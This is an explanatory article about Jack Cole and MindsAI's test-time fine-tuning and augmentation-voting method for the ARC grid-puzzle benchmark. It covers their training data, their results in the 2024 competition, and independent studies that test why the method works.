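# Jack Cole and MindsAI's test-time fine-tuning method for ARC

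## The ARC puzzles and the model MindsAI trained for them, from 2023

Since 2023, Jack Cole has competed with the team MindsAI on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet meant the puzzles to test whether a system can learn a new rule from a handful of examples, rather than apply a skill it has already practised. MindsAI takes a small language model and trains it on many ARC-like puzzles. For each test puzzle, the team's method briefly trains the model again on that puzzle's examples (test-time fine-tuning, or TTFT), then collects the model's answers to rotated and flipped versions of the puzzle and submits the most common one. In 2024 the method got the highest score in the main ARC competition, on a benchmark where neural networks had at first scored close to zero. Harder versions of ARC have since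 appeared, and the original set is now called ARC-AGI-1.

### The puzzles

Each ARC puzzle, or task, has a few demonstration pairs (an input grid with its correct output grid) and one or more test inputs. A grid is a rectangle of up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. Cole and Osman (2025) give an easy example in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*. Its three demonstration inputs show scattered coloured pixels. In the outputs, every red pixel has gained four yellow pixels at its corners and every blue pixel has gained four orange ones at its sides, while cyan and magenta pixels are unchanged. The solver gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rule from the demonstration pairs and then draw the complete output for each test input. It gets two attempts, and an attempt earns credit only if every cell is right.

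ARC-AGI-1 has 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private ones. The organisers score competition entries on the private tasks, which they have never published. The training tasks are the easiest and the private ones the hardest, so scores on the public evaluation set are a poor guide to private scores. In mid-2024 MindsAI's system scored 54% on the public set and 33% on the private set. *State of the art*, a set of reading notes by an ARC competitor, quotes Chollet's explanation for such gaps: public tasks leak into training data, developers tune their systems on them, and the public set probably contains more easy tasks. Private scores are also imperfect, because with only 100 tasks, one lucky answer adds a full percentage point. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that now runs the competition, acknowledges that some 10,000 submissions over the years carry a risk of overfitting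 to the private set.

Search programs dominated the first public contest, held in 2020 on the competition site Kaggle. The winner, who goes by Icecuber, wrote 142 grid transformations by hand and had a program try chains of up to four of them until one turned the demonstration inputs into their outputs. The program solved 21 tasks on the leaderboard. Together, the 2020 teams solved 49% of the private set, and ARC Prize says all of those solutions came from some form of brute-force search. Machine learning scored about 1% on the hidden tasks, compared with 29% for symbolic methods, according to *GPT-4 and the ARC Challenge*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

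Deep learning usually needs thousands of examples of whatever it has to predict, but an ARC task gives only a handful, and the network has probably never seen the rule behind them. The largest grids have 900 cells, each in one of ten colours, so there are 10^900 possible grids of that size, and only one is correct. Cole and Osman add that earlier tests of learning from few examples were easier. In Mini-ImageNet, a collection of image-classification problems, every problem is about recognising objects, so a network can reuse one good set of visual features and learn almost nothing new. Reusing features can do harm on ARC, because what counts as an "object" differs from task to task, and a network with a fixed definition of an object will sometimes divide the grid wrongly before it starts to work out the rule.

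### The team and the 2023 ARCathon

The forum thread also shows how slowly the language-model approach progressed at first. The thread's author was evidently a member of MindsAI, since they later claimed the lead in the 2024 competition there. After ten months of work, the author's fine-tuned models had reached 17% on a public set of 100 tasks. GPT-4, prompted without any solved tasks as a guide, got 7%. In a later post, the author reported 22% on Kaggle, which they believed was the best result for any single system, as opposed to a combination of several.

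Chollet and Lab42, a non-profit AI lab in Davos, ran contests called ARCathons in 2022 and 2023. Cole and Osman write that an early version of the MindsAI method took first place in 2023, but their paper doesn't give its score or list what that version contained. The same year, they published an article with Lab42 titled "Dataset-induced meta-learning (and other tricks)". Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and the title reflects the hypothesis behind the whole project, that the right training data could teach a network to pick up new rules. Earlier researchers had looked to special architectures or search instead.

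Mohamed Osman is Cole's co-author. Michael Hodel, of the Institute of Neuroinformatics at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, was the team's third member in 2024. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* credits all three with the team's score of 41% that July. MindsAI later became the core research team of Tufa Labs, an AI lab in Zurich.

### An encoder-decoder, in two versions

Cole and Osman publish figures for only two of the design choices described below, the size of the model and the amount of training. They say the other choices helped, but they support this only with scores for the whole system.

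They built on T5, a family of language models with two halves. The encoder reads the whole input, and each token (a short piece of text) can draw on every other token, including later ones. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time. Most chatbots run on decoder-only models, in which a token can draw only on what came before it. Cole and Osman think ARC requires two-way reading, and they report that their model did substantially better than decoder-only models of similar size. They did not test whether two-way reading or some other feature of the encoder-decoder design made the difference.

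The paper's model is LongT5, a variant of T5 for long inputs. In MindsAI's text format, a 30-by-30 grid takes 929 characters, so an ARC task with four demonstration pairs of that size takes more than 8,000.

The three ARC models that Cole has released on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, descend from CodeT5 rather than LongT5. CodeT5 is a T5 variant that the software company Salesforce trained on program code. Cole, who posts as "mindware", writes in *arc-codet5-660m* that the main model, with about 660 million parameters, keeps the full encoder but only 16 of the decoder's 24 layers. He found that cutting the encoder made the model learn less from each example, whereas longer training could make up for a shorter decoder. That training took roughly two years on specialised chips that Google provided free to researchers. A smaller model with 77 million parameters, which Cole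 describes in *arc-codet5-small* as suited to modest graphics cards, went through the same curriculum.

Both CodeT5 models were part of the team's 2025 competition entry. If two years of training preceded that entry, the CodeT5 work must have begun around the end of 2023 and overlapped with the LongT5 work. The cards give no reason for the change of base model, but it is consistent with Cole and Osman's observation that training on code raised ARC performance more than training on ordinary language did. The difference matters for reconstructing the system, because the paper's scores were obtained with LongT5, while the most exact description of the text format comes from the CodeT5 cards.

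### A puzzle as one line of digits

The model never receives a picture. MindsAI writes each row of a grid as a string of digits, one digit per colour, puts spaces between the rows, and joins all the grids of a task into a single line that begins with "solve:". The cards print a sample with two demonstration pairs and one test input. Read from top to bottom, the left column of this table is that prompt:

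| Text in the prompt | What it encodes |
|---|---|
| `solve: train` | The opening, before the demonstration pairs |
| `input1 000 010 000` | A 3-by-3 grid of colour 0 with one cell of colour 1 in the middle |
| `output1 11 3 3 10 111 101 111.` | Its output: colour 1 everywhere except the middle cell |
| `input2 00 02` | A 2-by-2 grid with colour 2 in the bottom right corner |
| `output2 5 2 2 20 22 20.` | Its output: colour 2 everywhere except that corner |
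| `test tinput1 0000 0300 0000 0000` | The test input, a 4-by-4 grid with one cell of colour 3 |
| `toutput1` | The cue for the answer |

Every output grid has a prefix of four items. In the first pair, 11 is the number of characters in the rows (nine digits and two spaces), and the two 3s are the height and width. The "10" lists the colours, 1 and then 0, in the order they appear when the grid is read row by row. The model has to answer in the same form, and the sample target in the cards is `11 3 3 10 111 101 111.` Since the decoder writes from left to right, it fixes the size and colours of its answer before it writes the first cell.

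That sample target is the output of the first demonstration pair. The cards give no answer for the 4-by-4 test grid, and two different rules fit both demonstration pairs. One rule is to draw a ring around the coloured cell and blank out the cell itself, which gives the rows 3330 3030 3330 0000. The other is to swap the two colours throughout, which gives 3333 3033 3333 3333. This ambiguity does no harm in a formatting sample, but MindsAI was careful to avoid it in training data.

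Putting the whole task in one line lets the network compare the pairs with one another. Some earlier designs for few-shot learning turn each pair into a vector separately and then average the vectors. Cole and Osman question how such a design would handle a task that mirrors red objects horizontally and blue objects vertically, when the test input contains both. The solver needs to know which direction goes with which colour, and averaging may lose that information.

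### Answering with a grid instead of a program

MindsAI chose to have its model write the output grid directly, an approach researchers call transduction. In the other approach, induction, the model first writes a program that performs the transformation, and a computer then runs the program on the test input.

Cole and Osman concede that induction has one large advantage over writing the grid directly, which is that anyone can check a program by running it on the demonstration pairs and discard it if it gets them wrong. But they argue that a program is harder to write than a grid. It has to be valid code, spell out every detail of the rule, and work on every input in the task, whereas a person who has seen the pattern can usually just fill in the answer. In the team's first trials, models that wrote code did worse than models that wrote grids.

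That result probably has more to do with small models than with programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had the far larger GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per task and kept those that reproduced the demonstration outputs. *State of the art* reports that this solved about half of the public tasks Greenblatt tried. MindsAI could not have copied the approach, because the paper's test conditions allow two hours on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

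### The training data

Four hundred training tasks are far too few to train a language model, so MindsAI generated more. One kind of generator works from a small puzzle language, a list of named functions that transform grids. Cole and Osman took the idea from Icecuber's 2020 program and from puzzle generators by the programmer Andreas Koepf. The generator picks functions and their parameters at random and builds a task from them. Because the rule behind each task was known exactly, the team could train the model to name the functions and parameters as well as to produce the output grid. A network can sometimes produce the correct grid by a shortcut, but the function's name identifies the rule itself. According to the paper, training on both targets gave more robust performance than training on either alone.

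Other generators focus on particular ideas. Some produce cellular automata, grids in which each cell changes step by step according to its neighbours, and others compute boards from mathematical equations. Repair tasks, in which the model restores a damaged pattern, exercise symmetry, progression and counting. Cole's own generators cover about 70 tasks outside these larger families. The team also wrote puzzles without grids, built from 100 operations on strings of symbols. In these, the model sees a few worked examples, as in ARC, and part of the task is to name the operation. Cole and Osman made most of these puzzles harder than typical ARC tasks.

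Much of the training mixture has no direct connection with puzzles. It includes reading comprehension, children's stories, mathematics problems, questions about images and 110,000 programming exercises. Cole and Osman reason that a network trained on many different tasks cannot rely on memorising any one of them and has to work out what each input requires. They think this is especially true of code, because continuing a program from the middle is often harder than continuing an English paragraph and requires keeping track of what every variable stands for.

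Cole and Osman deliberately overspecified their generated tasks so that the demonstration pairs determine the rule. The ambiguous ring example from the model cards shows why. If a generator produced thousands of tasks like it, and the ring was always the correct rule, nothing in the pairs would distinguish the ring from the colour swap. The network could get the answers right only by storing a preference for rings in its weights, and it would then apply that preference to tasks where the pairs indicate a different rule. Cole and Osman say they observed this kind of effect. In the ring example, adding a third pair with a larger grid would be enough to remove the ambiguity.

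In early 2024 the team added Hodel's RE-ARC. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) describes a separate generator for each of the 400 public training tasks. Hodel worked out each task's rule by hand and wrote a program that produces new pairs obeying it. If the original pairs all share a grid size, set of colours or number of objects that the rule does not require, the generator varies it. The programs have a median length of 40 lines, and each can produce at least 10,000 distinct examples.

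Cole and Osman credit RE-ARC with a further improvement. It isn't obvious why it should have helped, since it provides endless examples of 400 known rules and the private tasks use others. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) quotes Hodel's distinction between generalising within a task, to new grids under the same rule, and generalising across tasks, to different but related rules. Hodel called the second "much more relevant". RE-ARC directly supplies data for the first, but any gain on the private set has to come from the second.

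The training mixture for the released CodeT5 models also includes data listed on the model cards as "RE-ARC eval", which, judging by its name, is probably a counterpart to RE-ARC for the public evaluation tasks. If so, a high score by these models on the public evaluation set would mean very little.

Cole and Osman trained LongT5 in three sizes and tested each on the private set without test-time fine-tuning or voting. The small model scored 0%, the base model 5% and the large model 10%. The base model had seen all of the training data, but the small and large models had seen only about a tenth of it because the team lacked computing power. The large model's lead over the small one therefore shows that size helped. The effect of training is harder to judge because the team did not report results for a base model trained on the smaller amount. Since the large model beat the base model with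 a tenth of the data, Cole and Osman infer that size matters more than further training for a model working unaided, but the gap was only five puzzles. The large model still solved fewer than half as many tasks in this test as Icecuber's search program had in 2020.

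## Training on each test puzzle and voting, 2023–2024

MindsAI's fully trained base model solved 5 of the 100 private tasks on its own. It solved 39 when the team added fine-tuning on each task's demonstration pairs and a vote over several answers. Both steps run after the program has received the private tasks, and neither requires the answers to the test inputs.

### The procedure

To fine-tune a model on a task, the team needs examples with known answers. The only ones in a private task are its demonstration pairs, so MindsAI builds practice tasks from those. As Cole and Osman describe it, the procedure runs like this:

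1. Pick one demonstration pair and treat its input as if it were the test input. The other pairs remain as demonstrations, which gives a smaller task with a known answer.
2. Augment the smaller task: shuffle the ten colours, rotate, flip or transpose the grids, and reorder the demonstration pairs. Every grid in the task gets the same recolouring and the same rotation or flip.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 to build a training set.
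4. Fine-tune the model briefly on this set, updating all its weights.
5. Rotate or flip the original task in several ways and have the fine-tuned model answer each version, using beam search (explained below) to write the grid.
6. Undo the rotation or flip on each answer.
7. Count identical answers and submit the two most common.

The first four steps are TTFT. The last three are AIRV, which stands for "augment, inference, reverse augmentation and vote".

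Cole and Osman don't give the number of training steps, the learning rate or the number of votes. *Solution Summary* (2024), the nearest guide, describes Guillermo Barbadillo's rival entry, Omni-ARC. Barbadillo worked out much of the method from MindsAI's interviews and calls the result an extension of their approach. Omni-ARC trained for about 300 steps on each task, one practice task at a time, and then voted over 96 predictions. Its learning rate was higher at test time than in pretraining because the model had to learn each task quickly. MindsAI's settings may have been quite different, since Barbadillo used a different model, a decoder with half a billion parameters.

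Cole and Osman seem to have tuned the model separately for each task. They write of "adapting the model specifically to the current riddle", but they never state that they restored the pretrained weights before starting on the next one. Barbadillo also read the method as separate tuning and produced 100 separately tuned models for every submission. Tuning one model on all the test tasks together is also possible. The ARChitects (2025), who won first prize in 2024, did not switch to separate tuning until the following year's competition.

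Updating all the weights is the most thorough way to adapt a model, but it also takes the most computing resources. A common alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Cole and Osman chose full updates mainly because they were simple and reliable. They reasoned that ARC tasks require new abstractions, and that a method able to change every weight would certainly be powerful enough to form them. They acknowledge that lighter methods might also work, but report no comparison. Barbadillo tried both in pretraining and found no significant benefit from full updates, so Omni-ARC used LoRA, with 17 million trainable weights. It continued training the same added weights at test time.

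### One practice task, worked through

Suppose a task has three demonstration pairs of 2-by-2 grids, and the rule is to mirror each grid from left to right. Written with a space between rows, pair A is 12 30 → 21 03, pair B is 10 02 → 01 20, and pair C is 03 11 → 30 11. One practice task can be made by holding out pair B, putting C before A, rotating every grid 90 degrees clockwise, and replacing colours 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 5, 8, 3 and 6.

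| Role in the practice task | Original pair | After the quarter turn | After recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration (C) | 03 11 → 30 11 | 10 13 → 13 10 | 85 86 → 86 85 |
| Second demonstration (A) | 12 30 → 21 03 | 31 02 → 02 31 | 68 53 → 53 68 |
| Mock test (B) | 10 02 → 01 20 | 01 20 → 20 01 | 58 35 → 35 58 |

The model sees the two demonstrations and the grid 58 35, and trains to write 35 58. The quarter turn has changed the rule to mirroring from top to bottom. Of the eight rotations and flips (counting "no change" as one), four keep the original rule and four change it in this way. The model therefore practises mirroring in both directions and still has to read the direction from the demonstrations.

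There are 3 choices of held-out pair, 2 orders for the remaining pairs, 8 rotations and flips, and 10! = 3,628,800 ways to shuffle the colours, for a total of 174,182,400 variants. Most are duplicates, because this task uses only four colours and shuffling the other six changes nothing. Four colours can be replaced in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways, which leaves at most 241,920 distinct practice tasks. In Barbadillo's 300 steps, the model would train on about one in 800 of them. The number of variants also overstates how much there is to learn, since they all come from the same three pairs.

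### Beam search

The model writes a grid one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest way to produce an answer, greedy decoding, is to take the most probable token every time. This is risky on ARC because a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, and greedy decoding can't go back and change it. Even a model that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 900-cell grid correctly only about 41% of the time.

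Beam search keeps several unfinished answers at once. At each step it extends all of them and keeps only those whose token probabilities have the highest product. For example, a model might give a wrong first digit a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, while the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after the wrong digit and 0.9 after the right one. Greedy decoding picks the wrong digit because it is more probable, and ends with a product of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A beam search that keeps two answers also extends the right digit, and selects that answer because its product is higher, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

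Cole and Osman expect this pattern to be common on ARC. Each task has a single correct answer, and once the model strays from it, the rest of the grid becomes harder to predict, so the probability spreads over many tokens. They accept that a model is sometimes confidently wrong, in which case beam search will keep the wrong grid.

### The vote

A beam search returns answers that are all different, so they cannot be counted as votes. AIRV gets repeated answers by giving the model the same puzzle in different orientations. Orientation can change the model's answer because the model reads a grid as text, row by row. A quarter turn changes a horizontal line, which is one run of identical digits, into a vertical line, which is a single digit in each of several rows.

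In the example above, let the test input be 20 31, for which the correct output is 02 13. After a quarter turn clockwise, the input is 32 10. A model that has grasped the turned rule writes 10 32, and turning this back gives 02 13. Suppose the eight orientations, once reversed, produce these answers:

| Answer after reversal | Votes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 02 13 | 4 | Nothing |
| 13 02 | 2 | The model turned the grid upside down instead of mirroring it |
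| 02 31 | 1 | The model mirrored only the first row |
| 22 13 | 1 | One cell has the wrong colour |

The program submits 02 13 and 13 02, and the first earns the credit. The vote works here because the mistakes differ. Cole and Osman justify voting in general by saying that a grid can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. They compare voting with AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system, which groups its candidate programs and chooses from the largest group. Voting doesn't help if the model infers the same wrong rule in most orientations, although a correct answer that comes second in the vote can still earn credit as the second attempt.

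### What each part added

In Cole and Osman's tests on the private set, AIRV raised the scores of all three LongT5 models, and TTFT raised them further.

| Model | Plain | AIRV | TTFT and AIRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 10% of the training data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base, all of the training data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about 10% of the training data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

Their abstract describes these gains as boosts of "up to 260%" from AIRV and "a further 300%" from TTFT. Both numbers are ratios for the base model (13/5 = 2.6 and 39/13 = 3), so the percentage increases are 160% and 200%.

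The rise from 5 to 13 probably reflects both AIRV and beam search, because the AIRV runs also used beam search, which Cole and Osman do not list for the plain runs. The rise from 13 to 39 measures what TTFT adds to a system that already votes. They report no run with TTFT alone, so it is impossible to tell how much voting still contributes once the model has trained on the task.

A score of 39 on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points, and the gain from TTFT is far too large to be sampling noise. The rise from 5 to 13 is about twice its standard error if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so its size is quite uncertain. Barbadillo's results also support a large gain from TTFT, since one of the Omni-ARC models went from 11 solved tasks to 33 with it.

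Pretraining may also affect how much TTFT helps. In the table, TTFT added 26 tasks for the base model, 7 for the small model and 8 for the large model. The large model trains more slowly, which could have hurt it under a time limit. But the small model trains fastest and gained the least, so Cole and Osman argue that speed cannot be the whole explanation. The remaining difference is that the base model had fuller pretraining. If a base model trained on 10% of the data had scored between the small and large models, at 12 to 26 tasks, the additional pretraining would account for at least 13 of the base model's 39 tasks.

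Cole and Osman attribute the paper's two-hour limit to the competition environment, which gave them one P100, an older Nvidia graphics processor. The 2024 competition did provide a P100, but it allowed 12 hours, as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2024) notes in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. For 100 tasks, that allows about seven minutes per task instead of 72 seconds. The shorter limit may come from an earlier contest. Because MindsAI could have trained and voted for six times as long in the 2024 competition, the table's scores are not directly comparable with those from that year's leaderboard.

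### The 2024 competition

MindsAI already held the record when ARC Prize opened its competition in June 2024. ARC Prize puts that starting record at 33%, while Mitchell gives 34% for the team's 2023 result. The team reached 39% within two weeks, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024). The best score in Cole and Osman's table is also 39%, but they do not say whether it came from the same run.

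The team passed 40% in mid-July and was at 43% three days later. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 4* (2024) reprints a post by Cole from 22 July: "We will miss you 42. 43 now". At the end of August, only four teams were above 30%, and ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 6* (2024) reported another MindsAI record, which it described as a 13% increase. If that means 13 points above the starting 33%, the score was about 46%. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) reports that by late October the record had risen by more than 20 points since the launch, but it does not name the team that held it. MindsAI finished with 55.5%.

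It is not clear what produced the improvement. Mitchell, writing when the score was 43%, thought that most of the rise came from using more computation to generate examples and train on them. That was an outsider's guess based on interviews, and Mitchell also wrongly believed that the model wrote programs rather than grids. Cole and Osman attribute their best result to "more optimizations and extended ARC training", but don't say how much each contributed. The large effect of pretraining in their table makes it plausible that the extended training helped.

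Cole and Osman give their best 2024 score as 58%, but ARC Prize's official figure is 55.5%. They do not explain the difference. Most likely, the 58% came from a run outside the official competition, perhaps after it closed on 10 November. The ARChitects similarly had an official score of 53.5% and a late submission that scored 56.5% but did not count. MindsAI leads by about two points whether one compares the official scores or the higher ones. On 100 tasks, a lead that small is not evidence that its method was better.

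The first prize of $25,000 nevertheless went to the ARChitects, because ARC Prize required winners to publish their code and MindsAI chose not to. Osman later explained that the prize was too small to justify giving away the full pipeline. Barbadillo's Omni-ARC came second with 40%. ARC Prize acknowledged that its incentives did not suit research start-ups and said it would redesign its leaderboards for 2025. Nobody won the grand prize, which required a score of 85%.

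### Who had the idea first

Test-time training is older than MindsAI's work. Cole and Osman describe TTFT as a form of it and cite a 2020 paper by Yu Sun and colleagues, who used the technique to help image classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Sun's group had no labels for the test images, so they trained the network on a substitute problem, identifying which way up an image was. Every ARC test task, by contrast, comes with solved examples, so the model can practise exactly what it will have to do.

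Cole and Osman claim to be the first to succeed on ARC by training the network during evaluation, and others' accounts from 2024 support them. Barbadillo calls MindsAI's method the most relevant earlier work and says the team considered test-time fine-tuning its biggest contribution. Mitchell's article describes MindsAI fine-tuning on augmented demonstrations, which the team called "active inference" at the time. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 5* (2024) linked to that article on 2 August, months before other groups published their own tests of the technique on ARC. Those groups cited Cole's team.

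It is less clear whether MindsAI was already doing this in 2023, because Cole and Osman do not say whether their ARCathon entry included TTFT. By December 2024 the technique had spread well beyond MindsAI, and ARC Prize listed it as one of three new kinds of approach behind the year's progress.

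## Cole's account of why it works, and how others tested it

Cole and Osman's scores show that TTFT works, but not why. Their 2025 paper gives an explanation with several parts, only some of which they measured. From late 2024, other groups ran experiments relevant to most of this explanation, usually with different models and on the public evaluation set.

### Cole and Osman's explanation

Cole and Osman see ARC as mainly a perception problem. Even a few basic concepts allow a nearly unlimited number of grid transformations, so the two doubt that any explicit search can cover them. Deep learning has done best on perceptual problems, such as recognising images and handling language.

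Cole and Osman describe deep learning as a combination of a network and an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. Normally the optimizer stops when training ends, and users get a network with fixed weights. They argue that new abstractions come from the network and optimizer working together, and that an unfamiliar ARC task requires new abstractions, so they keep the optimizer running during the test.

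Cole and Osman think one benefit of test-time fine-tuning is that the model can abandon a wrong first reading of a task. Their example is a puzzle with several coloured lines, where the answer is the colour of the line that crosses no other. A solver might decide that the answer is the colour of the thinnest line, because the first few pairs happen to fit that rule too. It then looks at thickness and ignores the crossings that would expose the mistake. They think the solver has to process all the grids again with the right idea from the start.

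TTFT can correct this mistake only if some demonstration pair contradicts the wrong rule. Suppose the uncrossed line is also the thinnest in pairs A and B, but not in pair C. When the procedure holds out C, a model that picks the thinnest line gives the wrong colour, and the optimizer shifts the weights towards the right colour. If the uncrossed line were the thinnest in all three pairs, both rules would give correct answers on every practice task, so tuning would not correct the mistake.

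Cole and Osman also propose that fine-tuning improves precision. A model may find the right rule and still get a pixel or two wrong, which earns no credit. They attribute these errors to the network's limited depth or capacity, and expect training on the task to remove them. They did not test either benefit separately. Counting near misses before and after tuning would be a simple test of the precision claim, but they do not report such a count.

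Their account of pretraining is more speculative. They believe it teaches habits that every ARC task needs: grids come in pairs, a rule should hold for all the pairs, and a simple rule is more likely than a complicated one. They cite research in which longer training moved complex features into a network's earlier layers, a process they call "sedimentation". They suggest that if the basic habits also settle there, the network has more room to form new features during TTFT. Their evidence is that the fully pretrained base model gained more from TTFT, but they don't report examining the layers.

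Cole and Osman suspect that their encoder-decoder beat decoder-only models because it reads in both directions. In a decoder-only model, the tokens of an input grid cannot draw on the output grid that follows, so the model has to represent the input before it processes the output. This may be a handicap, but TTFT still greatly improved the Llama models in the experiments below, all of which are decoder-only.

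### Taking the method apart

The most detailed independent test came from MIT. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on synthetic ARC-like tasks. For each test task, they then trained a separate LoRA adapter on up to 250 practice tasks, which they built much as MindsAI did. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they changed one at a time and tested a billion-parameter model on 80 public evaluation tasks.

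| Version | Tasks solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the outputs of the remaining demonstrations | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Practice on single pairs, with no other pairs as context | 18 |
| No transformed versions of the practice tasks | 13 |
| No TTFT | 5 |

The paper's claim of up to six times the accuracy of the fine-tuned baseline comes from this result. The main text gives the rise as 5% to 29%, but the appendix lists 29 as a number of tasks, and the reported drops only make sense if it is one. As percentages, the scores are about 6% and 36%.

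The results support Cole and Osman's view that the model benefits from specialising in one task. The model solved seven fewer tasks with a shared adapter than with the full method. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that because ARC tasks all look alike in format, they push a shared set of weights in conflicting directions. The model solved eleven fewer tasks when it practised on single pairs, so it seems to gain from practising how to infer the rule from the other pairs, as well as from seeing more inputs with their outputs. These results don't show whether tuning corrects wrong readings or cleans up stray pixels, since either would raise the score. The three-task difference is small enough to be chance, and the group chose its training settings on these same 80 tasks, which may make the full method look better than it is.

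Two other results match what Cole and Osman saw. The three-billion-parameter model beat the one-billion-parameter model before tuning, but they scored the same afterwards. Models trained on different mixtures of synthetic data also had similar scores before tuning and quite different ones afterwards, which is some independent support for the idea that the value of pretraining appears mainly with TTFT. However, the tuned model did best when the group left out the practice material that a language model had written, so more data was not always better.

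TTFT and voting together raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on all 400 public evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure reached 53.0% when it started from a model trained by a Cornell-led group. Adding that group's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9% (62.8% in the paper's table), compared with 60.2% for the average person. Akyürek and colleagues caution that Llama may have seen the public tasks during its original training. The combined system scored 47.5% on ARC Prize's semi-private set, which has 100 unpublished tasks for testing outside systems.

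They also tried TTFT on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, without any preparatory training on similar problems. With ten examples per task, the average score rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, so the benefit extends beyond grids. The largest gain was in completing sequences of brackets, a task that has strict rules and little to do with perception in the ordinary sense. The score for evaluating logical expressions step by step fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

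### Perception or programs

If ARC is mainly perceptual, a model that writes grids directly should do better than one that writes programs. The Cornell-led group ran a well-controlled test of this. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained copies of one Llama model on the same synthetic tasks, some to write output grids and others to write Python programs. The two kinds of model had similar overall scores, but each failed most of the tasks that the other solved. Which tasks each kind solved changed little when the group retrained the models from different random starting points.

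The division partly fits Cole and Osman's account. On ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style tasks grouped by concept, grid-writing was better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. Program-writing was better at counting and at tasks that combine several concepts. "Perceptual" thus describes a large part of ARC but not all of it. Cole and Osman fairly cite the study as validation of TTFT, but Li and colleagues say their finding contradicts the MindsAI team's preference for transduction.

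The study also fills a gap in MindsAI's results, which include no run with TTFT alone. Instead of a vote, Li and colleagues used reranking: the model generates candidate answers, and the program picks those the model finds most probable across several augmented versions of the task. Their grid-writing model had these scores on the public evaluation set:

| | Without TTFT | With TTFT |
|---|---|---|
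| Without reranking | 29.1% | 39.3% |
| With reranking | 35.3% | 43.0% |

TTFT added about ten points without reranking and about eight with it. Reranking added six points to the untuned model and fewer than four to the tuned one. Their gains therefore partly overlap, but each technique still helps when the other is present. If AIRV behaves similarly, most of MindsAI's gain came from tuning, though voting also helped.

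The program-writing model scored 38.0%, and the combination reached 56.75%. Better tuning also allowed a grid-writing model to solve many tasks that had seemed to require a program. Akyürek and colleagues report that Li's grid-writing model solved 42.2% of the tasks that the program-writing model could solve, and that it solved 73.5% of them with their own version of TTFT.

Li and colleagues also found that their models did better than people on the fifth of tasks people find hardest, and worse on the fifth people find easiest. Cole and Osman say pretraining gives a model the human preference for certain simple transformations. But at least in Li's models, which were trained on short Python programs, the learned preferences were only partly human.

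### How much pretraining is necessary

Cole and Osman call substantial pretraining on ARC tasks "indispensable" for the best results with TTFT. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) tested CompressARC, a system with no pretraining. It has 76,000 parameters, starts each task from random weights, and trains only on that task. It solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes on each.

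CompressARC looks for the shortest description of a puzzle. A network turns a block of random numbers, z, into all of the puzzle's grids, including the missing output. Training adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of z, a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, to minimise

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids).

The KL term measures how much information z has to carry about the puzzle. The cross-entropy term measures how much more information is needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. Together they approximate the length of a program that prints the puzzle, apart from a constant. The formula does not include the missing grid. Liao and Gu rely on Occam's razor to predict it, reasoning that the shortest description of the known grids will probably fill in the missing one by the same rule.

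They followed the training on a puzzle in which light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box gets a colour according to its position. After 50 training steps, the network was drawing the lines. After 200, it was also drawing blobs of colour that stopped at the lines. After 350, the boxes on the four sides had the right colours, but the middle box took longer. The network had no earlier training, so the rule came from its design and the optimizer's work on this single puzzle. This is the clearest support for Cole and Osman's claim that a network and an optimizer can form a new abstraction during the test.

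But the design contributed a great deal. Liao and Gu built the network so that rotating, flipping or recolouring a puzzle changes its answer in the same way, except where they deliberately broke the symmetry. They also gave it operations suited to grids, such as shifting everything by one pixel, and used the public training tasks to guide their choices. When they trained a U-Net, a standard image network, on each puzzle's demonstration pairs, it solved only 0.75% of the tasks. CompressARC therefore shows that some of the habits Cole and Osman describe can come from a network's design instead of pretraining, but not that a system can match MindsAI without pretraining.

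A less specialised network can also work without a separate pretraining phase. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, the pseudonymous programmer mvakde trained a 28-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the public training tasks, ConceptARC and the demonstration pairs of all the evaluation tasks at once. It scored 27.5% on the public evaluation set after two hours on one GPU. The model learned to predict input grids as well as outputs. mvakde suspects this is why it succeeded, but acknowledges that the way it encodes positions might be the reason instead.

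A small model with ARC-style pretraining can score much higher. N8Programs describes one in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, a decoder-only model with 50 million parameters that solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks after training on three billion tokens. TTFT on all its weights, followed by a vote over 128 augmented candidates, raised its score to 47.75%. Pooling the answers of three separately tuned copies gave 51.5%.

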